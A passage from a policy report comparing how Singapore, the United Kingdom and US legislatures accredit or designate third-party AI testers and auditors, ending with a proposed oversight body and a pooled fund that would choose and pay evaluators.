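| Impartiality | No separate criterion | A continuing duty to find and reduce risks |
| Comparison with other laboratories | Not in the published criteria | Required where available and appropriate |
| Finances | Must be sustainable | No separate requirement |
| Term | 12 months | Four years, normally with a visit every 12 months |

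The foundation expects clear evidence for a tester's findings, so it may ask about some of the missing items during its technical assessment, but a customer can't assume it will. For example, an accredited firm might report that a chatbot gave harmful answers to 3% of prompts without estimating how much that figure would vary with a different set of prompts. An assessor working to ISO/IEC 17025 would have to raise the omission if it affected the validity or use of the result.

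Impartiality is a bigger gap. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, a testing firm interested in the programme, said at the foundation's May event that accreditation lets testers prove their independence as well as their competence. But the published criteria contain no test of independence, and they do not stop a firm from advising a company on its chatbot and then testing it. ISO/IEC 17025 does not forbid this outright either, but it would require the laboratory to manage the conflict.

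The foundation charges no fees, so it has one less reason to be lenient: it loses no income when it rejects a firm. But it also wants to build up the market for AI testing and introduces accredited firms to potential customers, which gives it an interest in accrediting firms. Peers check whether national accreditation bodies are too lenient. The foundation's published terms include no such outside check, and accreditation bodies abroad have no duty under the Global ACI arrangement to recognise its decisions.

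In return, Singapore got a working scheme quickly. The foundation accredited its first firms less than five months after the announcement. Because firms must renew their accreditation every year, the foundation can raise its criteria as methods improve. It could, for instance, adopt the international test standard that IMDA and EnterpriseSG proposed in April.

The programme was designed for firms that test generative AI applications, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot, not for organisations like METR that examine frontier models. AI agents will probably be its next difficulty. On the day of the launch, IMDA released a second starter kit, for testing agents. Testers using it examine the outcome, the tools the agent used, the information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). A firm that is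 good at testing chatbots may not be good at this, so customers will need to check which kind of testing its accreditation covers.

### The three models in the UK roadmap

The UK government considered accrediting AI assurance firms and decided that it was too early. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted more than 524 companies in a market worth about £1 billion a year, but could not tell how good their services were. DSIT compared three ways to improve the quality of these services.

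One was to certify or register individuals. A professional certificate shows that someone has developed expertise in a subject. Registration is more demanding, because an industry authority assesses a person's skills and experience against professional standards, as in dentistry or law. DSIT's example was the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a standard of competence for the whole profession and recognises specialisms within it.

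Another option was to certify assurance processes. A firm that tests how well models perform could have its testing method certified, so that customers would know what to expect. DSIT thought this could make services more consistent, but worried about cost and delay. It cited a survey about Common Criteria, the security evaluation standard behind the EU's EUCC scheme, in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the price. A certified process is also hard to change, and DSIT feared that certificates would imply agreement on best practice where none existed.

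The remaining model was for UKAS to accredit firms, which would offer them a recognised mark of quality and access to foreign markets. DSIT objected that assurance firms' work varies so much that general requirements for all of them would be hard to write, and that few suitable standards existed. It suggested that accredited management system certification might be the most feasible way to raise firms' quality in the near term. UKAS has since moved from a pilot to full accreditation of BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

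DSIT's objection applies less strongly to ISO/IEC 17025, which the roadmap does not discuss. A laboratory is accredited for particular tests, so UKAS would not need one set of technical requirements to cover bias audits, hacking tests and reviews of company policy. Certifying an assurance firm's management system would be easier, but would not show that the firm's tests are valid.

### Why the United Kingdom put individuals first

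DSIT chose professionalisation partly because customers could not judge the quality of assurance and firms could not find enough people with the right mix of skills in machine learning, law and governance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, found that AI auditors had no clear route into the work and that firms relied on training them in-house. A qualification might attract more people to the work and help customers choose among them. DSIT thought professionalisation could start with auditors, because auditing was more mature than the rest of the market.

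This option also had organised support from BCS, the professional body for IT, which had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. BCS now leads the work and says its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap. A professional body will naturally see more promise in professional qualifications than an accreditation body might, though that does not make the choice wrong.

A personal qualification does little to reduce the pressures on a tester's employer. A qualified tester may work for a firm that drops inconvenient results or can't afford to lose its largest client. Gujarat's environmental auditors were skilled, but their honesty depended on the arrangement they worked under. A code of ethics could help if a professional body can expel members who break it, but the code DSIT proposed is voluntary.

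DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026. BCS chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its industry advisory group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year it is supposed to write the code of ethics, draw up a framework of skills and competencies, and map the information assurers need from their customers. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, published after the launch, describes the code and the framework as still to be done. A certification or registration scheme would come later, so the consortium does not yet decide who may assess AI.

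*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountancy institute ICAEW, quotes the institute's head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah, as saying that an existing standard, ISAE 3000, can be applied to AI. Accountants use ISAE 3000 for assurance work other than audits of past accounts, such as checking a company's report on its emissions. Mallowah acknowledged a debate about whether the standard is sufficient. It can govern how an assurer gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion, but it contains no method for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

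### Designation by government in the United States

American legislators have mostly left accreditation bodies out and let government decide who may assess AI. They usually call an approved assessor an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and risk. The table summarises the main measures as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, with their status in October 2026.

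| Measure | Status | Who approves assessors | What assessors must show or do | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency keeps a register | AI auditors must register by 2029 | The measure is aimed at auditors |
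| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | Assess AI systems against the state's risk standards | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No authority specified | Be competent, and financially independent of frontier companies | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Hold a licence and verify that developers are reducing catastrophic risks | Yes, very large frontier developers every six months |
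| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft June 2026 | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Hold a licence and assess frontier models for catastrophic risk | Audits twice a year |

The drafters of many of these measures acknowledged that standards for AI and its assessors were lacking, and drew on existing federal, state and international guidance. None of the provisions that Kalkar and colleagues describe names ISO/IEC 17025, ISO/IEC 17020 or ISO/IEC 17065, or requires accreditation. An agency could still accept an accreditation certificate as evidence. In California, for instance, accreditation for a relevant AI test would help a laboratory show that its methods are documented.

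California decides who may call itself an IVO but does not require anyone to hire one. Organisations that want the designation must obtain it by 2028. The state may end up with well-qualified verifiers who have little work, unless insurers or large customers begin to ask for their reports.

Connecticut tries to create demand for verification by offering companies a legal benefit. A company whose system passes can obtain what the law calls "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which may help it if someone sues. This gives companies a good reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. The pilot allows at most five verifiers, and the state will have to watch each one closely.

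Unlike California, Illinois requires audits of catastrophic risk assessments but does not specify an authority to approve the auditors beforehand. "Competent" and "financially independent" could therefore mean different things to different developers until a regulator or a court interprets them. An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees is not financially independent of it in the ordinary sense, so METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, might meet this condition more easily than a commercial audit firm.

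The two federal proposals would combine a duty on developers with a licence for assessors. They differ less than they seem to on who would be in charge, because CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. At the current pace of about one release every two months, a leading developer would release roughly three models between assessments. Neither proposal had become law by October. Other states are further behind. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence. The attorney general could revoke the Ohio licence if the holder's methods became obsolete, which is a sensible provision for this field.

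The Great American AI Act draft would override some state laws on AI governance. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small evaluator might refuse to examine a model whose failure could cost billions. But the draft would protect even negligent evaluators. The French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over PIP's breast implants, and an American IVO would apparently be protected from a claim on similar facts.

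Most of these measures are about catastrophic risk, and Kalkar and colleagues think that focus is too narrow. They point to a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants would fall far below that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which uses need an IVO based on how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether they could contest a decision. The same model might then need verification when an employer uses it to screen applicants, but not when staff use it to draft emails.

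### The case for waiting

The British argument for delay is that premature official recognition can do harm. Once a government recognises certain tests, firms will sell those tests and customers will stop asking whether better ones exist. Small firms with good ideas may not be able to afford the process. DSIT was also spending £11 million on new assurance methods, and fixing the requirements just before the results came in would make little sense.

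But assessment goes ahead anyway, on terms set by the companies being assessed. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their embedded evaluators without waiting for a law or a standard, and decided whom to invite. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation on developers' terms will come to seem normal, and that the whole field will then be organised around developers' questions. They report that leading developers and the Trump administration now back a voluntary accord based on self-regulation. Illinois will need auditors in 2028 whether or not the standards are ready. A government cannot keep the market open by waiting for better information, because customers, developers and evaluators are already forming habits.

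Delay is easier to defend for some tests than for others. Nobody has a validated way to measure how much a model would help an amateur attack a hospital, so an official mark for that test would be premature. Tests of whether a chatbot reveals customers' account details are much simpler, and Singapore's approach of accrediting testers for a limited scope, then reviewing them after a year, seems less risky for those tests.

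### The case for using existing accreditation bodies

UKAS, ANAB and their counterparts already know how to assess organisations, handle complaints and suspend a body that fails to meet requirements. Their peers evaluate them, and their decisions can be recognised abroad. A government that relied on them would not have to create a new institution or new criteria for record-keeping and impartiality. Several, including the Singapore Accreditation Council, have also shown that they can work in AI by accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001.

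Even people who want a new institution would use parts of this system. Kalkar and colleagues suggest ISO/IEC 42006 as one source of criteria for designating IVOs. They would also have an independent body accredit the organisations that certify individual evaluators.

However, accreditation bodies can't make a developer open its systems to an evaluator or stop it from replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one. Compulsory accreditation did not end this kind of switching among clients of Nevada's cannabis laboratories. Even competent evaluators are of limited use if their methods can't support the conclusions people draw from the results, and accreditation bodies are not set up to do the research needed to improve those methods.

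A law could fill the first gap by requiring access and taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer, while UKAS or ANAB would still judge evaluators' competence, so the objection applies only to accreditation without such a law. But none of the American measures in the table divides responsibility this way.

### The case for a new oversight body

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most complete alternative. A designation and oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check their work, but would never itself evaluate AI. It could be a new organisation or part of an existing one, and it need not belong to the government. They model it partly on ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees in the United States through expert peer review.

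The body would designate each IVO for particular types of work. An organisation good at evaluating AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking ability. This resembles a scope of accreditation, though the categories would be broader than a named laboratory test. If no IVO had all the necessary skills, several could work together, with one responsible for the result.

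At first, the criteria would cover what reviewers can already check: technical expertise, knowledge of the field in which people use the AI, and quality management. A small IVO could meet the quality management criterion with detailed protocols and declarations of conflicts of interest, without a compliance department. The body would also require IVOs to use validated methods as researchers developed them.

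Individual evaluators would also need a certificate, earned partly through proficiency tests and renewed periodically, as holders of one privacy qualification do every two years. An IVO's designation would depend on its staff having current certificates. The plan combines the British focus on individuals with Singapore's focus on firms.

After designation, the body would review some evaluations chosen at random, along with high-stakes evaluations and those that had prompted credible complaints. Random selection alone could miss problems. Suppose an IVO completes 20 evaluations in a year and words five of them too favourably. If reviewers pick two at random, the chance that they pick none of the five is (15/20) × (14/19), or about 55%. Reviewing every high-stakes evaluation as well would at least cover the ones that matter most. An IVO that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo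 the analysis or run more tests at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new assignments.

### Who would choose and pay the evaluator

Pooled funding is the most distinctive part of the proposal. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's evaluators to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. To prevent this, the law would make AI companies pay fees into a common fund, with higher fees for systems that needed more evaluation. A fund administrator, housed in the oversight body but separately governed, would choose and pay the IVO.

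In a hypothetical case, a developer's new model needs a test of its hacking ability, and three IVOs submit plans costing $0.9 million, $1.2 million and $2 million. A committee would first check whether each plan is technically adequate and secure. The cheapest IVO has nobody who can test agents, so the committee would reject it and compare costs only between the other two. The developer could object if the chosen IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick the one it expected to be most lenient. The IVO would receive payment as it reached agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence, and the amount would be the same however the model performed.

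The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, which an evaluator's client rarely wants to pay for. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.

The plan would also have an arbitration authority make a binding decision if a developer refused to provide information. Every evaluation would produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations. The full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and also to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something.

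Fees from listed companies finance the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and drug companies' fees help pay for reviews by the Food and Drug Administration, a public agency. Both cases show that an industry can finance its overseers without controlling them. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and neither case involves a fund that assigns private evaluators to companies. The experiment in Gujarat is closer evidence for such a fund. Voluntary arrangements look fragile. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

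The strongest objection to the plan is that it first needs legislation, a designation body, a fund administrator, an arbitration authority, certifiers for individuals, and institutions to validate methods. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these do not exist or have no mandate for the job. These bodies would all need people who understand AI evaluation, but there are few such people, and many of them already work for AI developers as staff or contractors. If an oversight body hired 30 good evaluators to inspect the IVOs' work, the IVOs might not have enough evaluators left to do that work.

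A single body would also be a single target for political pressure. A government that disliked findings about a favoured company could change the criteria for designation or cut the approved budget, which would affect every IVO. Kalkar and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that it may be wise to keep the body outside government, but it could not be completely separate because it would still need the government's power to collect the fees.
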